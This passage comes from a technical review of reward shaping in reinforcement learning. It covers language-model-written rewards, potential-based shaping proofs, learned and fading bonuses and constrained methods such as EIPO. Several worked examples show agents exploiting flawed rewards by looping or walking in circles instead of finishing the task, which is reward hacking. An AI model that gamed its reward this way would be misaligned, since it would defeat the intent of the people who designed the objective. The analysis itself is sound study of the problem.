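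Their main experiments use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the *one-shot* condition the model writes a reward once. In the *iterative* condition it can revise the reward up to three times, after short training runs that produce success rates and warnings about likely faults. Each agent then trains for 3,000 episodes, and the study averages success over ten runs:

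| Task | True reward only | One-shot | Iterative | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Generated rewards helped greatly where the true reward was almost useless, but hurt on two tasks where agents were already learning from the true reward. The one-shot results also varied widely. In a separate test on DoorKey 8×8, which paired each of five generated rewards with each of five training seeds, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success.

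Two kinds of failure recurred. Sometimes the model misunderstood the interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. In other cases, called *reward flooding* in the study, small rewards at every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One reward function for DoorKey 8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

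This looks like a changed optimum rather than just slow learning. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 per step totals 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Even if the agent spends one step in five turning, circling earns about 1.6. Wang and colleagues add that giving a bonus only once prevents this accumulation but can still change which behaviour is optimal.

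One-shot success on DoorKey 8×8 rose to 79% for Haiku, 91% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro when the prompt described the interface fully and listed common mistakes. Revision then produced no statistically reliable improvement in any of six comparisons. Flawed rewards may therefore become less common as models and prompts improve. But high success within 3,000 episodes is evidence only that the rewards preserve the intended policy within that training budget.

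### Building in the weakness

One objection to tuning a reward around an agent's weakness is that the agent may keep behaving as if it had the weakness after someone fixes it. The designer might do better to fix the weakness and leave the reward unchanged.

Another of the 2010 experiments illustrates the objection with a grid that has a dark room in the middle, where the bird cannot tell two locations apart. With the true reward, the bird wastes time going in and out of the room and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The tuned reward penalizes places where the bird's model makes errors, so the bird walks around the room and eats 0.0895 worms per step. Sorg points out that the optimal behaviour would be to go straight through. A fixed penalty on the room would therefore hold back a later agent that could navigate it.

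The actual penalty is less of a problem because it depends on the agent's measured errors. An agent with an accurate model of the room would incur little penalty there and could take the shorter route. The recency bonus, by contrast, stays just as large when the bird learns to track the worm. So whether a tuned reward persists after the weakness it was tuned for is gone depends partly on what the reward measures. This seems a good reason to prefer rewards based on the agent's own errors over rewards for particular places or actions.

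A related objection is that the computation used to search for a reward could instead have made the agent less limited. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of mitigation. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward makes a limited agent do better than the true reward does, ignoring the computation needed to find it. *Strong mitigation* requires the agent to do better even when that search counts toward the agent's computation limit.

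Their design nests one search inside another. An outer learner, the critic, picks a reward function, and an inner agent, the actor, uses it to plan its actions. The critic then evaluates the reward function by the true reward that results. They compare this design with a conventional agent that uses its entire budget to plan with the true reward.

In a small foraging world, the nested agent did better than the conventional one when allowed less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, the conventional agent did better, and with a planning depth of 11 it was optimal. On the board game Othello, the nested agent needed up to nearly twice as much time per decision for the same amount of planning, yet it won more games than a conventional agent given equal time. All these games were against one fixed opponent, so some of the advantage may be specific to that opponent. In a taxi-driving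 task, the nested design did well when given an accurate model, but one version did badly when the actor had to learn the model.

The nested design also partly addresses the first objection. The critic still evaluates rewards by the true return, and the true reward is among its options. If the actor's planning improved, the critic could in principle drop a reward that had become a hindrance. This protection lasts only while the critic keeps running. If the designer stops the search and keeps the reward, that reward is again one fitted to the old actor.

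## Potential-based rewards, fixed and learned

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based rewards never change which policies are optimal, whatever the environment or agent, provided the theorem's conditions hold. An optimizer that searches over potentials, instead of over rewards directly, has this guarantee only if it meets those conditions, and several published methods for learning a potential violate them.

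### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ be a bounded function of the state, fixed before training starts, and let

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent pays Φ(s) on leaving s and collects γΦ(s') on arriving at s'. Over the first T moves of a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of F is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same power of γ, so these terms cancel and leave only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Since γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. The shaping reward therefore lowers the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and doesn't change how the policies rank. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the result holds whatever they are.

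In the corridor, the most helpful potential is V* itself, which is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B, 1 at C and 0 at the goal. The shaped reward for moving forward from A is then 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. It is also 0 from B and from C, where the goal reward of 1 cancels Φ(C). Moving back gives −0.081 at A, −0.171 at B and −0.19 at C, and these penalties equal the true return lost by each move. The agent can therefore choose the best move from the immediate reward alone, without looking ahead. The simple greedy Q-learner that got stuck forever with a potential of 1 at A would now make at most one wrong move per cell, or three in total. However, using this potential requires already knowing V*, which training is supposed to find.

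A potential-based reward can still give an agent a net reward for going in circles. Suppose Φ is −1 at A and 0 elsewhere. Leaving A gives 1, and returning one move later gives −0.9, discounted to −0.81, so a lap between A and B earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With discounting, endless laps earn a total of 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1. But an agent that walks straight to the goal earns the same 1 on its first move, and then gets the 0.81 for reaching the goal. Bahrpeyma also corrects a common description of the theorem by noting that loops may earn shaping reward, but never more than any other behavior.

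### What the necessity half says

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if F does not have the potential-based form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some environment and true reward.

A small construction shows why. Take an F that depends only on s and s', and let G be a state that ends the episode, with Φ(G) = 0. If F had the right form, moving from s straight to G would pay −Φ(s), so the only candidate for the potential is Φ(s) = −F(s, G). If this candidate fails, then for some pair of states

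F(s, s') + γF(s', G) ≠ F(s, G),

which means that the detour through s' earns a different total bonus from the direct route. Now build an environment where the agent at s can choose only between these two routes, and set the true rewards so that the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better. Adding F reverses the choice. (A move that stays in the same state needs a slightly different construction.)

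The environment and the true reward are both chosen here so that adding F changes the optimal policy. A reward term can be safe without being potential-based, although, as Bahrpeyma notes, people sometimes read the converse as ruling this out. The corridor's bonus of 0.1 isn't potential-based, but it is safe in the corridor unless the door sticks. An F that copies R is safe in every environment because it only doubles the reward, but the converse covers only terms fixed without knowledge of R.

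### Where the episode ends

The proof requires the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), to vanish or be the same for every policy. In a task that ends, the term may differ between policies. The usual remedy, which Grześ analyzed in 2017, is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode can end. This is easy when a designer writes Φ by hand, but a neural network trained to output potentials will not output zero in those states unless someone constrains it to.

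Suppose episodes in the corridor stop after three moves, and a network has learned Φ(C) = 1.2 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Walking straight to the goal earns 0.81. The agent could instead wait one move at A and then walk to C, arriving as the episode ends. Waiting gives a true return of 0, but the leftover potential adds 0.9³ × 1.2 ≈ 0.875, so waiting becomes optimal. Treating the potential as zero at the cut-off removes the 0.875 and restores the original optimum.

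Goal states can cause the same problem even without a time limit. If the network outputs a potential of −2 for G, entering G from C gives a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 before subtracting C's potential, and the agent does better by never finishing.

### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential usually keeps changing while the agent trains. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the proof survives this if the two terms are paired correctly:

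F_k(s, a, s') = γΦ_(k+1)(s') − Φ_k(s),

where k counts moves. The potential that the agent collects on arrival has to be the one it pays on its next departure. A weight that changes over training has to go inside the potential and follow the same rule.

Replay makes this requirement hard to meet. Most deep reinforcement learning agents store past moves and train on them many times, and the potential changes in the meantime. Bahrpeyma warns in particular against updating the arrival term of a stored move but not its departure term. In the corridor, suppose that Φ was 0 everywhere when the agent stored its moves, and that Φ(B) has since risen to 0.5. Updating only the arrival terms gives every move into B a bonus of 0.45 but gives moves out of B no penalty. The bonus is well above the threshold of 0.19, so looping becomes optimal.

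Leaving the stored rewards unchanged can have a similar effect, because the learner may combine a recent move into B with an old move out of it, and their rewards were computed under different versions of Φ. Recomputing both terms under the current Φ is safer. At any moment, the agent then has a fixed potential that preserves the optimal policy. However, its learning targets change whenever Φ does, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn that policy despite these changes.

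Another difficulty arises if Φ depends on the learner's own value estimates, because the same action in the same state can then receive different rewards at different times. The environment's states therefore no longer determine a single shaped reward under which a policy could be optimal. Bahrpeyma argues that invariance can be stated only for a much larger process whose state includes the learner's internals, and that this does not justify claiming it for the original environment. This seems right, though the cancellation along each trajectory still removes the most obvious way to exploit the bonus.

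### Two claims of invariance that fail

In 2015 Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a way to turn any advice reward into a potential. The agent learns an auxiliary value function from the advice reward and uses it as a changing potential over states and actions. They claimed that this method preserved the optimal policy. Behboudian and co-authors later showed by proof and by experiment that the method can change the optimal policy, according to Bahrpeyma.

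The dependence on actions alone can change which action the agent prefers. The sum still collapses to −Φ(s₀, a₀), but the agent chooses a₀. Suppose Φ is −0.2 for moving back at A and 0 for everything else. An agent that will walk straight to the goal afterwards now values moving back first at 0.729 + 0.2 = 0.929, against 0.81 for moving forward. Starting with Φ at zero only postpones this, since the agent will return to A after Φ has changed.

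Adding Φ back when the agent compares actions fixes the error. But Behboudian and co-authors found that their correction removed much of the method's benefit in their tests, so part of the original speed-up may have come from the bias. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged, applies the advice directly to action selection and gradually reduces its influence to zero.

The other, more recent claim comes from *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025), which rewards an agent for being in states that resemble an expert's. Malomgré and Simoens write that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged because the reward depends only on the state, and they cite the 1999 theorem.

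The theorem doesn't imply that. A reward that depends only on the state the agent enters can equal γΦ(s') − Φ(s) only if Φ is the same for every state, which makes the reward constant. The corridor's bonus for entering B depends only on the state entered, and at 0.3 it changes the optimal policy. A bonus closer to the paper's is worse. Suppose the expert's demonstration passed through A, B and C, and the agent gets β each time it enters one of them. Staying in the corridor forever is worth β / (1 − 0.9) = 10β, while stepping from C into the goal is worth 1. Any β above 0.1 therefore makes it optimal never to reach the goal.

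Malomgré and Simoens also require the bonus to decay to zero. This eventually restores the original optimum, but it would do so for a bonus of any form, so requiring the bonus to depend only on the state contributes nothing. Their method often sped up learning in robot locomotion experiments, but those experiments don't test whether it preserves the optimal policy.

### Potentials from the agent's own values

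Since V* is such a good potential, an obvious idea is to use the agent's current estimate of it. In 2010, Grześ and Kudenko tried a version of this, learning values over a simplified set of states and using them as a potential over the full set. In 2025, Adamczyk and co-authors used the agent's current value estimate directly. Bahrpeyma reports that they proved convergence for agents that store values in a table and found faster training across the Atari games.

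Here the potential and the agent's value estimate depend on each other. Shaping with Φ lowers each state's optimal value to V* − Φ. If Φ is the agent's estimate of that lowered value, the only consistent solution is Φ = V*/2, which gives 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 in the corridor. The best actions stay the same. But a value table of all zeros gives a potential of zero, so in a sparse-reward task the method can't help an agent reach the goal for the first time.

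The method has the form the theorem requires, provided that the implementation pairs the terms correctly and sets terminal potentials to zero. Bahrpeyma lists it as exactly preserving only in this structural sense. The guarantee does not automatically carry over to neural networks with replay, and because Φ depends on the learner, it is also unclear what exactly is preserved.

### Potentials learned from other tasks

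Learning the potential beforehand avoids most of this. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 method by Zou and co-authors that fits a prior over shaping rewards to data from many tasks. The theorem applies in full if the method transfers a potential that is frozen before training on the new task begins and is zero at terminal states. It does not apply if the method transfers an unrestricted reward. A potential that continues to adapt on the new task needs the pairing for changing potentials.

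A frozen potential preserves the optimal policy even if it fits the new task poorly. If most of the earlier corridors had their goals at the left end, the learned Φ would be high at A, like the potential that trapped the greedy Q-learner, but walking right to G would still be optimal.

### Potentials from vision-language models

Φ can also be learned from preferences between images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a vision-language model pairs of images from a robot's training and ask which is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers to score images, and use the scores, squashed to between 0 and 0.9, as Φ. The vision-language models are small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and on seven robot-arm tasks they picked the right image only 48% to 75% of the time. Always picking the first image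 would have been right 49.5% of the time.

The study compares this with adding the same kind of learned score directly to the true reward. The scores improved on the true reward alone in all five main tasks when used as a potential, but hindered good policies in three of them when added directly. On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly, while adding the scores directly could do worse than the true reward alone.

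Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial labeller of known accuracy. When every label was reversed, agents started out slower than those trained on the true reward alone but later overtook them, possibly because even a misleading potential made them explore more. This directly demonstrates the theorem's practical value, although most comparisons rest on five runs per method.

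The conditions are nearly met. The method sets terminal potentials to zero and recomputes both terms of every stored reward whenever Φ is retrained, so the agent solves a series of problems that each have the right optimum. The possible exception comes from the time limit, because episodes end only after 500 or 280 moves and not on success. If the implementation doesn't treat the last state as terminal but the designer scores only what happens before the limit, a potential term remains in the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value at the start of an episode is at most 0.9 × 0.99^500 = 0.006 for the longer episodes and 0.054 for the shorter ones, so it would matter only for policies that succeed very late.

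### Potentials for language-model agents

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained model to judge a language-model agent's progress on a task. For each task, they first use the task description and one successful attempt to build a list of milestones, numbered from 0 for no progress to 1 for completion. The model then places each situation on this scale, and that position is the potential.

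They add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, but discount the resulting rewards by γρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The terms no longer cancel. The state reached after k moves leaves behind

γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^(k−1) Φ(s_k),

which is a bonus for being in promising situations. Zhao and colleagues say openly that the result is not classical policy-invariant shaping. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a route that gets halfway on its first move and then goes nowhere earns 0.5. A route that shows no progress until it completes the task on its fourth move earns a reward of 1 plus a potential of 1, discounted by 0.5³ to 0.25. The dead end wins.

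Setting ρ to 1 would cancel the intermediate terms but not the final one, because the potential at the end of an episode isn't zero. An agent would then prefer getting 90% of the way for certain, worth 0.9, to a 40% chance of finishing and otherwise ending with nothing, worth 0.8.

The method still worked within its budget. In all six combinations of model and environment, it raised success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points over GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same task. The final potential may also be useful as partial credit. But the improvement can't be attributed to a reward that preserves the optimal policy.

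Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims to preserve the optimal policy. The method, MeRLa, adds a learned score to the reward model that trains a chatbot. A small network computes the score from a prompt and a response. It learns from 64 auxiliary tasks, mainly by distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones. A penalty pushes the score towards a sum of differences in potential between consecutive tokens (word fragments).

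The invariance theorem assumes that the reward has exactly the potential-based form, but the penalty only encourages that form. The proof also has a more basic problem. With γ = 1, the differences add up to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. The policy can affect this total because it writes the response, which is the terminal state. The proof's contrary conclusion is based on the total depending only on the initial and terminal states.

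Suppose two responses have base rewards of 1 and 0.9 and potentials of 0 and 0.5. At the paper's shaping strength of 0.3, the second response has a total reward of 1.05 and beats the first. If the potential of finished responses were zero, shaping would add the same total to every response to a prompt. This would preserve the optimum, but the score could not help separate preferred responses from rejected ones, which is what it is trained to do.

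MeRLa reached a 90.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, against 84.3% for GRPO alone. Chu reports that the small departure from the potential-based form was beneficial. That is plausible because the base reward is an imperfect model of what people want, so changing its optimum may be an improvement, even though doing so gives up invariance.

For language models, one alternative preserves the optimal policy exactly. Chan and co-authors (2024) spread a response's final score over its tokens without changing the total, and Bahrpeyma lists this method as provably equivalent to potential-based shaping.

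### The empty category

Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review sorts 21 methods that add a changing reward to the true one by what drives the changes and what has been proved about the optimal policy. Six of the methods, including the learned intrinsic rewards of Zheng, Oh and Singh, adjust the reward according to measured performance. None of these six has been proved to preserve the optimal policy exactly. Five have no formal guarantee, and the sixth has a convergence proof that Bahrpeyma does not count as exact preservation.

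The review presents this as an observation about a hand-picked sample, not an impossibility result. The sixth method is the obvious test, because Mguni and colleagues claim that it provides the missing combination. They train two agents at once: a Controller, which does the task, and a Shaper, which decides in which states to switch on an extra reward and picks a number a for each of those states. The Shaper's own reward includes the true reward, a novelty bonus, and a penalty each time it switches the extra reward on. While it is on, the Controller receives an extra γa(s') − a(s), so the Shaper's numbers function as a potential.

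The proof requires those numbers to be zero whenever the switch turns on or off. According to the paper, this is easy to ensure, but its printed algorithm has no step that does so. Suppose the Shaper picks 1 at B and 0 elsewhere, with the switch on at A and off at B. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9, and leaving B brings no penalty because the switch is off. Looping between A and B then earns 0.9 / 0.19 = 4.74, while going to the goal earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The listed settings also use mismatched discounts, 0.95 inside the extra reward and 0.99 for the returns.

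Mguni and colleagues have a proof for a version of the method that fills the empty category, but the printed algorithm doesn't implement that version. The algorithm may still work well. In a maze with an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the Shaper learned to reward the path to the better goal, and on four standard benchmarks the method matched or beat the methods it was compared with. A simple repair would be to set Φ(s) to the Shaper's number where the switch is on and to zero where it is off or the episode ends, then always give the full difference in Φ as reward, with the values paired correctly as the Shaper's numbers change.

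MeRLa doesn't belong in the category either. It chooses its score by how well the score separates good responses from bad ones, not by how well the trained chatbot performs, and it doesn't preserve the optimum. A potential learned over many tasks could belong. The outer loop would propose potentials, train agents with each one on practice tasks, keep the potential whose agents earn the highest true return, and freeze it for new tasks. Mguni and colleagues say that Zou's method fits a prior to data from many tasks, but this doesn't establish that it selects potentials this way.

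Such a search is mathematically possible. In the corridor, the outer loop would choose three numbers, Φ(A), Φ(B) and Φ(C), and no choice could make looping optimal. With the greedy Q-learner, it would discard Φ(A) = 1 and keep a potential close to V*.

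## Annealed and vanishing rewards

Potential-based rewards preserve the optimal policy because of their form. Another approach allows an added reward F of any form but shrinks it to zero as training goes on. The agent ends up training on the true reward alone, so F should not affect what it finally learns. This holds only in the limit, with no guarantee for any finite training budget.

### Why a vanishing reward should not matter

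Let b be the largest size that F currently has for any state and action. Rewards of at most b per step can change a discounted return by at most b/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal for R + F therefore has a true return within

2b / (1 − γ)

of the best possible, and this margin goes to zero with b. In a finite environment, the loss disappears before b does. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between the highest true return and the next highest. Once the margin is smaller than that gap, any deterministic policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R.

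In the corridor, the best deterministic policy returns 0.81 and every other one returns 0. The bonus c for entering B is never negative, so the factor of 2 disappears and the margin is 10c. The argument guarantees the right optimum once c is below 0.081. The actual threshold is 0.19, so the bound is conservative.

All of this concerns policies that are optimal for the current reward. It applies to the learner's final policy only if F becomes small in every state that matters, including those the agent rarely visits. The learner must also keep exploring and updating after F becomes small, for long enough to change its behaviour.

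### A linear schedule in the corridor

The simplest way to remove a bonus is to reduce its weight on a fixed schedule. Suppose the corridor's bonus falls linearly from 0.3 to 0 over 1,000 episodes. It reaches 0.19 near episode 367. If the designer stops training at episode 300, the bonus is still 0.21 and looping is still optimal.

Even after the crossing, the incentive to finish is weak at first. At episode 400, entering the goal from C is only 0.01 better than stepping back. By the end of the schedule, the difference is 0.19.

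How fast the learner responds depends on its learning rate. Suppose a Q-learner has been looping between B and C under the full bonus and has already learned that entering G is worth 1. If the bonus suddenly disappears, its estimate for stepping back starts at 1.58 and has to fall below 1 before it stops looping. This takes three more laps if each update overwrites the old estimate, and about 39 if the learning rate is 0.1, which moves the estimate a tenth of the way at each update.

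A learner that doesn't explore may never change its behavior in response to the bonus being removed. The greedy Q-learner from earlier usually falls into a loop. Its estimates for looping fall as the bonus fades, and once the bonus is gone, each lap multiplies them by 0.81. They approach zero but stay positive, while its estimates for the alternatives are zero, so it keeps looping. Its average true return is still about 0.10, the same as with a permanent bonus. This is a reason not to reduce random exploration to zero at the same time as the bonus.

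### Fading a potential

It might seem safer to fade a potential-based reward, since it preserves the optimum at any fixed weight. But if the weight w changes within an episode, multiplying the whole term by it breaks the cancellation. The reward for move k is then

w_k[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] = [γw_{k+1}Φ(s') − w_kΦ(s)] + γ(w_k − w_{k+1})Φ(s').

The first bracket is a proper potential-based term, with w_kΦ as the changing potential. The remainder is a bonus for arriving in states with high potential, which the agent collects while the weight is falling.

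This can do harm even with the ideal potential, V*. Suppose the weight falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 over the first five moves of an episode. An agent that walks straight to C arrives when the weight is 0.6. If it enters the goal immediately, it gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it steps back to B, returns to C and then enters the goal, it gets −0.114 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.534. The detour gives more because the weight on the penalty for leaving C has dropped to 0.2 by then. The best policy under this reward takes six moves to reach the goal instead of three, so its true return is 0.59 instead of 0.81.

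The remedy is to use only the first bracket, γw_{k+1}Φ(s') − w_kΦ(s), which preserves the optimal policy throughout the fade and at its end. Bahrpeyma gives this pairing and notes that none of the scheduled methods in the August 2026 review uses it. The simple product also preserves the optimal policy if the weight changes only between episodes and Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, because each episode then has its own fixed potential.

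### Fading advice out of action selection

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, fade out advice instead of a reward. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, works as follows:

1. The agent learns its usual estimates Q from the true reward.
2. It separately learns a second set of estimates, here written P, from the advice reward alone.
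3. When acting greedily, it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξP(s, a).
4. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. (This C is a constant that the designer sets, not the corridor's cell.)

Once ξ is 0, the agent acts on Q alone, and the usual convergence results for the underlying learner apply. The guarantee therefore still requires the agent to keep exploring and to have enough time left.

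Estimating Q and P separately does not remove the wrong optimum while the advice fades. Behboudian and colleagues use Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its exploration. For any fixed behaviour, Q + ξP is the value of that behaviour under the reward R + ξF. With the corridor's 0.3 bonus as advice and C = 1,000, a learner whose estimates stay accurate would therefore loop until about episode 367, as it would with the linear schedule.

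Keeping the true values separate from the advice lets the agent change its choice as soon as ξ changes, without having to unlearn the bonus. A designer who has to stop at episode 300 can also set ξ to 0 and use Q alone. If the agent has explored a little and its estimates are accurate, Q already favours moving forward in every cell, because that brings the agent closer to a goal it sometimes enters by accident.

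Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice, which rewarded moving away from the goal, in a 2 × 2 grid. The agent still found the optimal policy. With good advice, the method sped up learning slightly in this grid and more clearly in a 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

These experiments support the guarantee less than they might, because the fade was tuned to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the best setting was C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice, but a designer who knew that the advice was bad would not use it. The two larger tasks had only good advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes fixed schedules because the agent can waste samples on bad advice and give up good advice too early. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving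 Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explicit shaping did no better than leaving the bonus in place on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which has very sparse rewards.

### Bonuses that shrink with experience

A fixed schedule reduces the bonus whether or not the agent has learned anything. A count-based bonus instead shrinks with each visit to a state, typically as β/√n on the nth visit. The error in an average of n samples shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus roughly tracks how wrong the agent's estimates might be. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this form to algorithms from 2008 that used it to keep value estimates optimistic, so that the agent would not abandon an action after barely trying it.

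Suppose the agent in the corridor gets 1/√n for its nth entry into B. The detour from C stops being worthwhile at the 28th entry, or at the 2,526th if γ = 0.99, where the threshold is about 0.02. With a bonus of 1/n, it stops being worthwhile at the 6th and 51st entries, respectively. A slower decline gives the agent more time to explore but also prolongs the distortion. In a large environment, each state's bonus declines only as the agent visits that state.

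Another option is to reward *information gain*, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. Caron and colleagues prove that this bonus goes to zero as data accumulate, and that the values of policies under the combined reward converge to their true values. They assume that the agent's beliefs converge to the true dynamics, which requires a model that can represent those dynamics and data from wherever the dynamics matter.

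The convergence can be very slow. For one standard kind of model, Caron and colleagues give the rate

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of inputs describing a state and action, and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α = 2 and four inputs, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. With twenty inputs it takes 4,096 times as much, compared with 4 times for a 1/√n bonus. These are rates for passively or randomly collected data, and an agent that chooses its data well might do better. Still, preservation in the limit means little if the limit is thousands of budgets away.

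Prior beliefs about reward can fade in the same way. Bahrpeyma describes a 2018 method by Marom and Rosman that gives the agent an initial belief about what each action earns. Observed rewards gradually outweigh this belief, and under suitable conditions Q-learning still reaches the true optimum. Lidayan et al. (2025) have a related result for potentials that depend on what the agent has learned so far, such as the fraction of rooms it has seen. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, its increases eventually become too small to make up for any given loss of true return, so the optimal policy is approximately preserved in the limit.

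### Bonuses that stay large

Some bonuses meant to fade never do. A common one rewards the agent for prediction error, on the theory that what it cannot predict must be new. This bonus fades in a deterministic environment, where predictions improve with practice, but persists when outcomes are random, because practice cannot make a coin toss predictable. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after an agent that stays in front of a screen showing static.

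Suppose cell B contains a display that shows 0 or 1 at random each time the agent enters, and the bonus is the squared error of the agent's prediction. The best prediction is 0.5, which always gives an error of 0.25. This is above the corridor's threshold of 0.19, so looping remains optimal forever, even after the agent has learned all it can about the display. A bonus based on information gain would go to zero, because further observations teach the agent almost nothing once it is confident that 0 and 1 are equally likely. A practical approximation is to train several models of the environment and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. Once all the models have learned that the display is random, their predictions agree and the bonus disappears.

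Real environments have similar traps. Forbes and colleagues mention agents in Montezuma's Revenge that seek out danger when given a popular novelty bonus, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls".

### Informative actions that the agent skips

Even a bonus that fades can lead the agent to miss the information it most needs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (October 2026) ask which policies exactly maximize various intrinsic rewards, leaving aside whether a learner would find those policies.

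The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but afterwards the machine's display stays off. Playing keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a known rule. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Inspecting is strictly more informative. An agent that inspects could generate equivalent display output itself, but an agent that plays can't infer from any finite period of silence that the alarm will never ring.

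| Intrinsic reward | What the maximizing policies do |
|---|---|
| Count-based bonus, over 64 or more steps | Always skip the inspection |
| Prediction error, any discount below 1 | Always skip the inspection |
| Empowerment (the agent's influence over what it will observe), any discount below 1 | Always skip the inspection |
| Information gain, any discount below 1 | Always inspect |

The count-based bonus is the most relevant case for vanishing rewards because it shrinks each time the agent sees a given symbol. But the active display shows a greater variety of symbols, so the agent collects more bonus from it before the bonus fades. The choice of mode is permanent, so the agent cannot make up the missed inspection later. The asymptotic argument depends on the agent being able to choose again once the bonus is gone, as it can in the corridor, where every episode starts again at A.

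Information gain also stops favouring inspection in the alarm example when there is no discounting and no time limit, because every policy then has the same expected total of two bits. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain does favour every strictly more informative policy when only finitely many kinds of world are possible and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability.

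Small changes to the reward formula can change which action earns more. Suppose one action reveals four random bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is information gain, the first action earns 4 bits and the second earns 3. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because the three separate changes add up to more than the single large change.

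### Letting the true return set the weight

A designer rarely knows in advance when a bonus will stop being useful. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) adjust the bonus's influence according to whether it is reducing the agent's true return. They start from the problem of maximizing the return under R + F, subject to achieving as much true return as the best possible policy. An exact solution would preserve the intended optimum even if the bonus never faded, because F could only affect which of the policies already optimal for R the agent learns.

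The best possible true return is unknown, so the algorithm, EIPO, trains a second policy on the true reward alone and uses that as the benchmark. The main policy trains on

(1 + α)R + F.

If it earns less true return than the benchmark, α rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. If it earns more, α falls.

The substitution weakens the guarantee considerably. In the corridor, if neither policy has found the goal, both have a true return of 0, so the constraint appears to hold, α doesn't change, and the main policy can keep looping. Forbes and colleagues also point out that EIPO has not been proven to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

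Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. The bonus was random network distillation, which rewards the agent for observations where one network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed random network. With a constant weight, this bonus had a 49% chance of beating the true reward alone, so it did not help on average. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the true reward alone and a 59% chance of beating a bonus that faded on a linear schedule. The linear schedule did better than the constant weight.

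This pattern did not appear on the games where the bonus mattered most, those where the constant bonus beat the true reward alone. On these games, the mean score relative to a standard learner was about 385 with the constant bonus, about 384 with the faded bonus, and 436 with EIPO, but the confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish the three.

Two experiments suggest why a fixed schedule falls short. In a small navigation task, Chen and colleagues scattered dots along a corridor far from the goal and moved them every episode. Because the dots always looked new, their bonus never faded with experience, and an agent that gave the bonus a constant weight did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO increased the bonus's influence for the first half-million steps and reduced it after about a million, once the agent had found the goal. In the Atari game Carnival, EIPO instead raised the bonus's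 influence late in training, and the score jumped at the same time, so a fixed schedule would have removed the bonus when it seemed to be useful.

### Fading bonuses in language-model training

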